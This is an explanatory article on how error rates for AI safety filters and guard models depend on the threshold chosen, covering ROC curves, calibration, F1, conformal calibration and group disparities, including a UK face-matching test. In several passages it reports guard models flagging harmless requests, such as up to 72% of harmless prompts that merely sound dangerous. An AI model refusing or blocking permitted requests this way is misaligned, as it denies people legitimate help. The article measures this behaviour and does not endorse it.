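# Safety claims that hold only at the threshold where they were tested

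## What a threshold is and how it limits a safety claim

Companies often screen requests to their AI systems with a filter, a program that blocks requests it classifies as harmful. A typical claim is that the filter "blocks 98% of harmful requests". The filter gives each request a score, which is higher the more likely the request is to be harmful, and blocks every request that scores at or above a cutoff called the threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the filter block more requests, so its owner can raise 98% to 99% at any time, or to 100% by blocking everything. The claim leaves out the threshold used and how many harmless requests the filter also blocked.

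*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025), a notice from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, advertises safeguards that help customers block "up to 88%" of harmful text and images. The notice gives no false positive figure, test set or filter setting, although customers choose the setting themselves. According to AWS's user guide for the product, *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the filter rates its confidence that content is harmful as none, low, medium or high. The Low setting blocks only content rated high, Medium also blocks content rated medium, and High blocks everything except content rated none. These settings are three thresholds on one score, so a customer who runs the filter at Low cannot tell from "up to 88%" how much harmful content gets through.

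AI companies use "capability threshold" differently in their safety frameworks, to mean a level of dangerous ability in a model at which they commit to stronger safeguards.

### One classifier at three thresholds

Suppose a classifier, a program that sorts requests into harmful and harmless, scores each request and flags those above a threshold. The scores of harmless requests follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of harmful requests follow the same curve centred on 3. The curves overlap, so every threshold produces two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the classifier flags. The miss rate is the share of harmful requests that it does not flag, and recall is the share that it does. A threshold of 1 is one standard deviation above the harmless mean, so the classifier flags 15.9% of harmless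 requests. The same threshold is two standard deviations below the harmful mean, so the classifier misses 2.3% of harmful requests. The table shows these rates for thresholds of 1, 2 and 3 and the results of applying each threshold to a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful.

| Threshold | False positive rate | Miss rate | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
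| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% | about 158,500 | 977 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | about 22,700 | 841 | 3.6% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 50% | about 1,350 | 500 | 27% |

The claim that this classifier blocks 98% of harmful requests is true at threshold 1, where its recall is 97.7%, but at threshold 3 it blocks half of them.

Precision, in the last column, is the share of flagged requests that are harmful. It depends on the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful, which here is 0.1%. With base rate b, recall R and false positive rate F,

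precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F).

Suppose a tester uses a set in which half the requests are harmful. Precision at threshold 2 is then 97.4%, compared with 3.6% in the traffic above, although neither error rate has changed. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which is about tools for predicting who will commit violence, gives rough figures for a much weaker classifier. About 70% of the classifier's "high-risk" flags are right when half the people go on to commit violence, about 25% when a tenth do, and about 10% when 3% do.

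Many classifiers give scores between 0 and 1 that look like probabilities. Calibration is how closely these scores match observed frequencies. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the inputs that score 0.8 are harmful. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, measured the calibration of a filter that screens chatbot replies. The paper grouped the filter's predictions by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The average gap was 4.3 percentage points, and a single rescaling of the scores cut it to 1.5. Calibration also depends on the base rate. In the invented classifier, a request that scores exactly 3 has a 99% chance of being harmful if half of all requests are harmful, but an 8% chance if one in a thousand is.

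The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. Each threshold is one point on the curve. The operating point is the threshold in use and the two error rates it produces on a stated population. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the whole curve as one number, the chance that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and the invented classifier has 0.983.

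### Where the cutoff acts

In an AI system, a cutoff can be in a separate classifier, in the model's trained tendency to refuse, or in its tendency to abstain (decline a question because it is unsure of the answer). Often only the classifier's cutoff is a number that anyone can read or set.

OpenAI's *Moderation* is a guide to a free classifier for text and images. The classifier returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories of harm, plus a yes-or-no flag for each. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which triggers the flag, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which does not. Developers can see the scores and apply their own thresholds, but the guide does not give the cutoffs behind the flags. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) does not give them either. It reports the area under the precision-recall curve,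 which ranges from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. That area summarises performance across all thresholds, so a developer who relies on the flag does not learn its false positive or false negative rate.

Other filters are language models that write "safe" or "unsafe". They have a fixed decision threshold and don't output a score, so *TWGuard* (2026) derives a score from the probability the model assigns to its first word. Picking the likelier word is the same as using a threshold of 0.5 on that score.

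Such a filter can also be adjusted with an instruction in plain language. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) told QwQ-32B, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, to write "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. On ToxicChat, a test set for toxic requests to chatbots, recall at a false positive rate of 1% rose from 21.5% to 40.1%. Moving a threshold only shifts the operating point along a fixed ROC curve, so the instruction must have changed the scores.

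When a chatbot refuses a request, there may be no score to inspect at all. Researchers can still infer a cutoff from behaviour with signal detection theory, which treats the model as if it scored requests and refused those above a threshold. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out, two observed rates are enough. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones, and let z convert a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

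d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

The first quantity, d′, is the distance between the harmful and harmless distributions. The second, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between them. For the invented classifier, d′ is 3 at every threshold, while c is −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 at thresholds 1, 2 and 3. Both formulas assume that the two distributions are normal and equally wide, which nobody can check from a single pair of rates.

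*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applied this to 13 models while varying the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions that precede the user's request. All 13 refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering. After controlling for the other factors, the type of prompt explained 29% of the variation in c and 8% of the variation in d′. The evidence comes mostly from ten open-weight models tested on 850 requests, since the three commercial models were tested on at most 30. Still, a refusal rate measured under one system prompt is a result at one hidden threshold, and a customer who rewrites the prompt changes that threshold without seeing it.

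A model's threshold for abstaining is also hard to set by instruction. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers told models to abstain from a four-option question whenever their confidence fell below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. The wording used for OpenAI's GPT-4o barely worked on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80, and on only 34.4% above that. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time when the stated threshold was 100. The threshold Gemma applied was therefore not the one stated in the prompt, and the effect of the same stated threshold varied with the wording.

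### What a result at one threshold supports

An error rate measured at one threshold supports a claim only about that threshold, applied to the same score, on the tested population, under the tested decision rule. Another version of the classifier may score the same requests differently, so a threshold of 0.5 could block a different set of them. The error rates also depend on which requests are in the tested population, and an average over that population can hide groups of users whose harmless requests the filter blocks far more often.

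The decision rule is the exact procedure that turns a score into an action, and published work can get it wrong. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) rechecked 21 reported operating points for filters that compare texts by similarity. The public code behind the reported figures used a computed ROC curve instead of counting the inputs flagged at the stated threshold, and interpolated between neighbouring thresholds where the stated one was missing. For one very simple classifier, the code gave a false positive rate of 50% at threshold 0.5, but only 23 of 1,500 harmless inputs, or 1.5%, were flagged at that threshold. Counting the flagged inputs changed at least one of the two error rates in all 21 cases.

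Some claims cover every threshold, so checking them requires the full ROC curve of each classifier involved. "Classifier A beats classifier B wherever the threshold lies" holds only if A's curve is never below B's. "No threshold brings both error rates under 5%" is true of the invented classifier, because its two error rates meet at threshold 1.5, where each is 6.7%, and moving the threshold in either direction raises one of them. Someone who had tested only threshold 2 could not know this without also knowing the shape of the distributions. Even a full curve applies only to the score and population used to produce it.

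### Why AUC does not replace the operating point

AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is a reasonable measure for comparing classifiers before anyone has chosen one. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) argued for threshold-free measures of toxic-comment classifiers because the choice of threshold can drastically change a result, and because people use the same scores with many thresholds or only to sort comments. But a filter in service has a threshold, and its users experience the errors that occur there. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) therefore uses the false positive rate at the fixed threshold, not AUC, to decide whether an update to the underlying model has damaged a filter.

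An operator who accepts false positives on at most 1% of harmless requests uses only the leftmost hundredth of the ROC curve, which contributes at most 0.01 to the area under the curve (AUC). If one classifier's recall were 30 percentage points higher than another's throughout that range, the difference would add only 0.003 to its AUC.

The invented classifier, with its threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, catches 75% of harmful requests. A second invented classifier has the same AUC of 0.983, but its harmless scores spread twice as widely, with a standard deviation of 2, and its harmful scores have a mean of 4.74. Its threshold for 1% false positives is 4.65, just below the harmful mean, so it catches only 54% of harmful requests. At a false positive rate of 15.9%, however, the second classifier catches more than the first, 99.7% compared with 97.7%.

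Chegini and colleagues found the same thing in a real model when they ran QwQ-32B as a safety classifier with reasoning on and off. On ToxicChat, the AUC was 0.958 with reasoning and 0.960 without. Recall at a 1% false positive rate was 19.3% with reasoning and 49.7% without, but at 5% the gap narrowed to 74.3% against 77.6%. The second task was checking whether an answer is faithful to a source text. Averaged over six datasets, reasoning raised AUC from 0.889 to 0.921 but lowered recall at the strict 1% threshold from 51.8% to 39.2%. On one of the six, however, a set of questions about Covid, reasoning raised recall at 1% from 26.6% to 70.6%.

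Their explanation is that reasoning pushes scores towards 0 and 1. A harmless request that the model misjudges scores near 1, as most harmful requests do, so a threshold high enough to exclude it also excludes most of them. A version of Llama-3-8B that they trained to reason about safety caught 76.9% of harmful inputs at the default threshold of 0.5, with a false positive rate of 15.3%. When the threshold was raised to lower the false positive rate to 1%, the model caught only 13.8%. Na examined a reasoning filter that gave 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, which leaves almost no thresholds to choose between. At a 1% false positive rate, it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

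The remedy is to report recall at the false positive rate the operator will use, but this takes many harmless examples. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening for dangerous biological designs, reports an AUC of 0.988 and a recall of 72% at 1% false positives for a gate that checks genetic sequences. The gate has a higher AUC than the invented classifier but slightly lower recall at 1% false positives. But the test included only 362 harmless cases, so about four of them determine the 1% threshold, and another sample of the same size could give a different threshold.

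## Setting the threshold before the test

The rule an operator uses to choose a threshold can matter as much as the classifier. The table applies five common rules to the invented classifier, again with 1,000 harmful requests in a million. F1, in the third row, combines precision and recall into one number.

| Rule | Threshold | False positive rate | Recall | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
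| Probability of harm at least 0.5 | 3.80 | 0.007% | 21% | about 70 |
| Cost rule, with a miss costing 99 false alarms | 2.27 | 1.2% | 77% | about 11,600 |
| Highest F1 | 3.35 | 0.04% | 36% | about 400 |
| False positive budget of 1% | 2.33 | 1% | 75% | about 10,000 |
| Minimum recall of 95% | 1.36 | 8.8% | 95% | about 87,600 |

The first three rules work only if the operator knows the base rate. The last two do not need it.

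### Costs and the default of 0.5

The cost rule weighs the two kinds of error against each other. Let c_FP be the cost of flagging a harmless request and c_FN the cost of missing a harmful one, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. For a request with probability p of being harmful, flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_FP, and letting it through has an expected cost of p·c_FN. The operator should flag when (1 − p)c_FP ≤ p·c_FN, which rearranges to

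p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99) = 0.01. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 0.5.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a general version in which correct decisions can also have costs. Suppose every flagged request goes to a human reviewer, who stops the harmful ones. Each review costs r whether or not the request is harmful, and each miss costs m, so the operator should flag a request when p, the probability that it is harmful, is at least r/m. A single threshold also assumes that every miss costs the same. Elkan's counterexample is card fraud, where approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of that payment.

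The rule also needs scores calibrated on the operator's traffic. Suppose a tester converts the invented classifier's scores to probabilities using a test set in which half the requests are harmful. A probability of 0.01 then corresponds to a score of −0.03, and a filter with that threshold flags 51% of harmless requests instead of 1.2%. Elkan showed how to correct the probabilities when the test set and the traffic differ only in base rate. In terms of odds, the correction multiplies each request's odds of harm by the base-rate odds in the traffic and divides them by the base-rate odds in the test set. Here that means dividing the odds by 999, so a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.001.

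A threshold as low as 0.01 requires very accurate calibration. Even after rescaling, the average calibration gap Na measured for the filter ResponseGuard was larger than the threshold. An average over all scores also gives little information about the requests that score near 0.01. If a classifier ranks requests well but its probabilities are wrong, Elkan advises experimenting to find the score that corresponds to the desired probability.

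The default of 0.5 follows from the cost rule only if the scores are calibrated and the two errors are equally bad. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare 13 guard models, which are classifiers that screen prompts and answers, on the grounds that developers often don't know the base rate they would need to tune the threshold. But 0.5 is a different operating point for each model. On a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito, ShieldGemma 27B flagged 2% and Granite Guardian 2B flagged 72%.

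A filter's results also depend on how often it applies the threshold. ResponseGuard can recheck an answer after every sentence, which gives a harmless answer many chances to cross the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it stopped 95% of harmful answers before they finished, but it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones.

### The threshold with the highest F1

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

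F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of harmful requests flagged, FP the number of harmless requests flagged and FN the number of harmful requests missed. Harmless requests that the filter correctly lets through do not enter the formula.

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui et al., 2025) tested guard models in English and seven Southeast Asian languages and varied the threshold for three of them. F1 peaked near 0.1 for ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, so results at the usual threshold of 0.5 understated how well they could perform. The third, Gemma 3 27B, is a general-purpose model prompted to act as a classifier. Its results hardly changed with the threshold, and it tended to flag too much.

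The benchmark's results for English answers on general topics show that a fixed threshold can be misleading. ShieldGemma 2B and 9B had almost the same area under the precision-recall curve (0.791 and 0.782), but their F1 scores were 0.422 and 0.646. The smaller model flagged 2.0% of harmless answers and the larger one 8.6%. Most of the larger model's apparent advantage therefore comes from where the threshold fell within its range of scores.

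*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proved that when scores are calibrated, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1. A calibrated classifier whose F1 peaks at a threshold of 0.1 therefore has a maximum F1 of 0.2. ShieldGemma 9B's F1 was far higher, so its scores are probably too low to be read as probabilities.

The proof also shows that maximizing F1 implies how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A calibrated classifier with a best F1 of 0.8 gets a threshold of 0.4, which the cost rule would give if a miss were 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. With a best F1 of 0.4, the threshold is 0.2, which implies that a miss is four times as bad. The ratio therefore depends on the quality of the classifier, even though that quality doesn't affect how much harm a miss does.

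The best threshold also depends on the base rate. If half the requests are harmful, the invented classifier reaches its highest F1, 0.93, at a threshold of 1.46. If one request in a thousand is harmful, its highest F1 is 0.41, at a threshold of 3.35. In that traffic, an operator who tuned the threshold on the balanced set would flag about 73,000 harmless requests per million, instead of the 400 flagged at 3.35.

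A high F1 is easy to get when the base rate is high. Lipton and colleagues proved that a classifier with no information maximises its expected F1 by flagging everything, which gives an F1 of 2b/(1 + b) at base rate b. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 guard models on 79,331 texts, 54.7% of them harmful. A filter that blocked every text would have an F1 of 0.707 on that set, and eight of the models scored lower.

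Most labels in that benchmark came from an automatic toxicity score, and any text scoring above 0.5 counted as harmful. When Harsh and colleagues raised this labelling cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7, the share of harmful texts fell from 90.6% to 24.5%. The F1 of Qwen Guard, the model with the highest recall, fell from 0.819 to 0.494, although its decisions had not changed.

### Limits on false positives or misses

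To use a false positive budget, the operator first sets an acceptable false positive rate, then scores a sample of harmless requests and picks the lowest threshold that stays within that rate. This method doesn't require calibrated scores, a base rate or any harmful examples. It assumes that the sample resembles the harmless requests the filter will receive, and it doesn't limit how many harmful requests the filter misses.

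*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) compares filters at their default decisions and under false positive limits. The table gives the results for 3,195 requests, of which 1,716 were harmless. Qwen3Guard appears twice because its middle label, "controversial", counts as harmful in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

| Filter | F1 at default | Harmless flagged at default | Recall at 5% limit | Recall at 10% limit |
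|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 0.888 | 11.6% | 78.6% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.885 | 8.6% | 46.6% | 87.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.877 | 11.1% | 51.2% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.861 | 7.7% | 66.1% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 0.784 | 29.3% | 43.2% | 57.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 0.765 | 4.8% | 66.1% | 74.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 0.747 | 5.1% | 62.3% | 70.4% |
| Shieldstral | 0.735 | 17.4% | 40.4% | 55.3% |
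| Qwen3Guard, loose | 0.640 | 5.9% | 47.1% | 61.9% |

The ranking changes a great deal. DeepSeek is second by F1, seventh at the 5% limit and second again at 10%. Its default decisions flag 8.6% of harmless requests, so the 5% limit requires a stricter threshold. Like other reasoning models, it scores most requests near 0 or 1, so it loses much of its recall at the stricter threshold. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B is sixth by F1, but its default decisions already meet the 5% limit, and at that limit it is practically tied for second.

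Iris Content Guard ranks first in every comparison of F1 and recall, but its developer, the AI company Reflection, also built the test set and trained the filter on its own safety policy. That advantage cannot explain why the other models change rank relative to one another.

The reasoning filter that Na examined also had a good F1 score, 0.787 on requests compared with 0.759 for ResponseGuard, even though it kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% budget. Na does not report ResponseGuard's recall at that budget, so the paper does not show how much better a filter with more evenly spread scores would do there.

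A minimum recall instead limits how many harmful requests the classifier misses. The operator sets the highest threshold that still catches, say, 95% of known harmful examples. At that threshold, the invented classifier flags 8.8% of harmless requests. With a minimum of 99%, it would flag 25%. This works only if future harmful requests resemble the known ones. That is a stronger assumption than the equivalent one for harmless requests, because people trying to get past a filter change their wording until they succeed.

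Harsh and colleagues ranked their 14 models by recall because they considered missing harmful content worse than flagging safe content. Without a limit on false positives, such a ranking favors models that flag more. Qwen Guard came first with a recall of 84%, but by the paper's counts it flagged 46% of the harmless texts. Both figures count the model's "controversial" label as harmful. Counting it as safe cuts recall to 47% and the false positive rate to about 7%, and moves the model from first to tenth.

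An operator can set both limits, but there may be no threshold that meets both. For example, a recall of 90% within a 1% budget requires a better classifier than the invented one.

### Why tuning on the test data flatters the result

Suppose a tester has 100 harmless requests and wants a false positive rate of 1%. The tester sets the threshold just above the second-highest score, so the filter flags exactly one request and the measured rate is 1%. The filter will flag a new harmless request if it scores above that threshold, which puts it in the top two of the 101 requests. If there are no ties, the new request is equally likely to take any of the 101 places, so the true rate is on average 2/101, or about twice the measured rate.

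Recall is also overstated. The hypothetical classifier catches 83% of harmful requests at a false positive rate of 2%, but the tester would report that 83% as its recall at a rate of 1%.

The error shrinks as the sample grows. Ovalle and colleagues chose their thresholds on the same requests they reported on, but they had 1,716 harmless requests, so a 5% limit allowed 85 flags. By the same reasoning, the expected rate on new requests is 86/1,717, or 5.01%, compared with a measured 4.95%. They also repeated the comparison with cross-validation, which sets the threshold on part of the data and measures recall on the rest. No filter's recall at the 5% limit changed by more than 1.2 percentage points.

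Choosing the best of many settings makes the error larger. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) tested 48 combinations of safety instructions and filter settings, with 50 prompts of each type, and chose the best from the same results. If all 48 combinations truly let through 40% of attacks and their measurement errors were independent, the best would show about 25% on average. The real combinations shared their prompts, so their errors were partly linked and the effect was probably smaller.

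In Abdulkadir's tests, the variation between runs was large enough to make the filter with the higher threshold look more effective. The "mild" filter blocked answers with a harm score of at least 0.5 and the "strict" one blocked only those at 0.8 or above, so on identical answers the strict filter could never block more. Yet without safety instructions, attacks aimed at producing malware succeeded 44% of the time with the mild filter and 38% with the strict one, because the model had written different answers in each run.

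The remedy is to choose the threshold on a calibration set, a separate sample used only for that purpose, and then measure the error rates once on the test set. If the tester adjusts the threshold after seeing the test result, the test set has become calibration data.

### Conformal calibration

A separate calibration set makes the measurement fair, but a threshold that flags 1% of the calibration set may still flag more than 1% of new harmless requests. Conformal calibration corrects for this. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, applied it to email filters as follows:

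1. Freeze the classifier, including any prompt it uses.
2. Collect n examples that are known to be harmless and that played no part in training, and score them.
3. For each new input, count the calibration examples that score at least as high. Call this number k.
4. Compute p = (k + 1)/(n + 1).
5. Flag the input if p is no larger than the false positive budget.

With 2,000 calibration examples and a budget of 1%, the filter flags an input if at most 19 of the examples score at least as high as it does. With 100 examples, it flags only inputs that score above all of them. The chance that a new harmless input does so is 1/101, just within the budget, compared with 2/101 for the tester's threshold in the earlier example. With fewer than 99 examples, p is always above 0.01, so the filter flags nothing. The value p measures how the input's score ranks among those of harmless examples, not the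 probability that the input is harmful or harmless.

The method guarantees that the chance of flagging a new harmless input is no more than the budget, whatever the distribution of scores. The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means the new harmless input could swap places with any calibration example without changing the probabilities. In practice, future harmless data must resemble the calibration data. The method guarantees nothing about recall or about error rates within particular groups of users.

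The guarantee also holds only on average across the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. With 100 examples and no tied scores, there is a 37% chance that the operator's threshold has an actual false positive rate above 1%. With 2,000 examples, the actual rate exceeds 1.4% about one time in twenty. Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 examples.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a bound for the particular threshold in use. If a share q of m harmless calibration examples score above the threshold, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true false positive rate is at most

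q + √(ln(2/δ) / 2m).

With 2,000 examples and 95% confidence, the second term is 3 percentage points, so a threshold set for 1% guarantees only 4%. Reducing that term to 1 point takes about 18,400 examples. The bound is conservative because it holds for all thresholds at once.

Bista and colleagues tested conformal calibration on 39,935 public emails, with phishing and spam as the harmful class. They compared it with an ordinary threshold chosen on a validation set, aiming for a 1% false positive rate with both. They scored the emails with BERT, a small language model they trained for the task, and with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, general models they prompted for a score.

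| Classifier | Ordinary threshold: false positive rate | Ordinary threshold: recall | Conformal: false positive rate | Conformal: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

Conformal calibration met the target for all three classifiers, but GPT-4o lost so much recall that Bista and colleagues would reject it as a filter at this budget. GPT-4o gave only ten different scores and Claude eleven, so there were few places to put a threshold. Two standard methods of recalibrating scores made no difference for these models, because both methods change the score values without separating emails that have the same score. Averaging three runs of GPT-4o, with its answers allowed to vary, separated many of these emails. Recall under conformal calibration rose from 28.5% with a single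 run of this kind to 73.2% with three, and the false positive rate was about 0.5% in both cases.

The comparison probably overstates the advantage over an ordinary threshold. The validation set contained 1,705 legitimate emails, so a 1% target allowed 17 flags. Claude's test rate of 4.0% would have produced about 68, and chance can't explain so large a difference. Either the validation emails differed from the test emails, or the procedure mishandled ties, for example by setting the cutoff at a score many emails shared and flagging them all. Conformal calibration does not improve the classifier's ranking, and Bista and colleagues note that an ordinary threshold at the same score would give identical results.

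The assumption that future data resemble the calibration data is hard to meet, even before traffic changes. Operators often know that an example is harmless only because a filter cleared it or a reviewer checked it, so their calibration examples are not a random sample of harmless traffic. If the filter itself cleared most of them, their scores will be too low, and so will the threshold. Even the difference between two public collections of legitimate email was enough to break the guarantee. BERT, calibrated on one at a 1% budget, flagged 2.1% of the other.

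## Measuring error rates for different user groups

Suppose a second group of people sends requests to the invented classifier. Their harmful requests have a mean score of 3, like everyone else's, but their harmless requests have a mean of 0.5 instead of 0, perhaps because they write in a dialect that is rare in the training data. The same threshold then produces a different false positive rate for each group.

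| Threshold | False positive rate, first group | False positive rate, second group | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 15.0 points | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 points | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 0.5 points | 4.6 |

Moving the threshold from 1 to 3 cuts the gap between the groups' false positive rates from 15 percentage points to 0.5, but raises the ratio from 1.9 to 4.6. Anyone who reports only the gap will therefore conclude that the higher threshold is fairer, while reporting only the ratio leads to the opposite conclusion. The gap is the extra risk that a harmless request from the second group will be flagged. Out of 1,000 such requests, the filter flags 150 more than it would for the first group at threshold 1, and five more at threshold 3. The ratio determines each group's share of the false positives when both send equally many harmless requests. In that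 case, the second group accounts for 66% of them at threshold 1 and 82% at threshold 3.

A ratio also depends on which outcome it counts. The four-fifths rule, a common convention, tolerates a difference between groups if the lower rate is at least 0.8 times the higher one. At threshold 1, the filter passes this test if we count the harmless requests it lets through (69.1% of the second group's and 84.1% of the first group's, a ratio of 0.82), but fails if we count the harmless requests it flags (a ratio of 0.51). *Group-Adaptive Threshold Optimization for Robust AI-Generated Text Detection* (Jung, Fuertes-Panizo and colleagues, 2025) describes the rule both as a ratio of at least 0.8 and as a gap of at most 0.2. At threshold 2, the false positive rates meet the gap version, with a gap of 0.044, but fail the ratio version, with a ratio of 0.34. Anyone who claims that a filter treats groups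 alike should therefore report each group's rate, so that readers can calculate any of these measures.

### A face-matching test at five thresholds

British police can use Cognitec's face-matching algorithm to search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test. The algorithm scores how similar two faces are, and a search with a threshold returns only photographs that score above it. Trained staff then compare the faces by eye.

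The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the full results. The laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, among them 60 Black women and 82 white women. It searched for them in a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, divided evenly among Asian, Black and white people and between women and men. The database held another photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches but not in 3,914 others, where any photograph returned was a false positive.

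| Threshold | Correct matches, everyone | False positives, everyone | False positives, Black women | False positives, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

The pattern is the same as in the invented classifier. As the threshold rises from 0.7 to 0.8, the gap between Black and white women shrinks from 56.7 points to 9.8, while the ratio grows from about 5 to about 100.

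A single volunteer probably determines the size of the ratio of 100. For all white volunteers together, the laboratory reports a false positive rate of 0.04% at threshold 0.8, with a standard error of 0.04%. The standard error is as large as the rate when one person accounts for all of a group's false positives. The gap in percentage points hardly depends on that volunteer. The evidence that Black women fare worse at this threshold is also strong without any ratio, since Black men had a rate of only 0.4% and the difference between the two groups has a p-value below 0.001.

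At 0.9 the false positives disappear, but differences in correct matches appear, so a claim that the algorithm shows no group differences at this threshold is true only of false positives. The algorithm found the right person in 97.9% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91.3% for white volunteers and 86.9% for Black volunteers. The lowest rate was 83.0%, for Black men. At 0.8 the rates for the three ethnic groups lie between 98.7% and 99.4%. The laboratory found all three differences between ethnic groups at 0.9 statistically significant at the 5% level, but it did not correct for multiple comparisons. With the simplest correction for three comparisons, the difference between white and Black volunteers (p = 0.033) would no longer be significant.

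The laboratory tested whether differences in false positives were statistically significant at a threshold of 0.8, but not at 0.85. It chose 0.8 because that was within the range police might use and the variation there was large enough to matter in practice. It judged the differences at 0.85 too small to be statistically significant. Testing at 0.8 is a sensible way to find out whether the algorithm has a problem, although picking a threshold after seeing the results makes p-values look somewhat stronger than they are. Testing only at 0.8 cannot show that the problem is absent at 0.85, where the false positive rate was 1.2% for Black women, or about seven searches, and zero for Black men and white people.

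This matters more because the laboratory counts a system as equitable if the variation between groups is not statistically significant. A test with fewer volunteers is less likely to find a significant difference, so an algorithm is more likely to pass it.

A false match harms the person in the database whose photograph comes up, rather than the unknown person the police are looking for, so the laboratory also counted which groups the wrongly matched people belonged to. When it weighted the searches equally across groups and set a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked wrong candidates and white men 4%. Without a threshold, the shares were 20% and 13%. The laboratory points out that a threshold makes the imbalance worse while reducing false matches for every group. When it reweighted the searches to match the ethnicity and sex of people arrested, the shares at 0.7 became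 9% for Black women and 29% for white men. This reweighting shows how false matches would be distributed in total, but it doesn't lower the false positive rate when police search for a Black woman.

### What a zero proves in a small group

No search for any of the 60 Black women produced a false match at 0.9, but the true rate could still be well above zero. If the true rate is p and the n observations are independent, the chance of seeing no false positives is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

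p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

For 60 people, counting each person once, the bound is 4.9%. Counting each search separately gives about 590 observations and a bound of 0.5%, which is too optimistic because the roughly ten searches for each woman are not independent. If one photograph of her resembles a stranger in the database, her other photographs probably do too. The appropriate bound is between the two, and a tester would need data on how false matches cluster by person to find it. To bring the bound down to 0.1% while counting each person once, a tester would need about 3,000 people in the group and no false matches.

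The laboratory does not report upper bounds. At a threshold of 0.8, it reports a false positive rate of 0.0% for white men, with a standard error of 0.0%. That standard error understates the uncertainty, because the usual formula gives zero whenever all the observations are the same, however few there are. The test included 86 white men, so the upper bound is 3.4% if each man counts as one observation.

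These bounds also apply only to a database of 180,000 photographs. The national database is about a hundred times larger, so each search has about a hundred times as many chances to find a similar-looking stranger. The test photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, but police often search with images from security cameras and doorbells. The laboratory warns that a change in image quality can shift the scores and require a different threshold.

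The Home Office has since bought another algorithm. The government's *Summary* describes it as usable "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". To judge that claim, a reader would need the settings, the number of people in each group and an upper bound for every rate reported as zero.

### Bias measures that use no threshold

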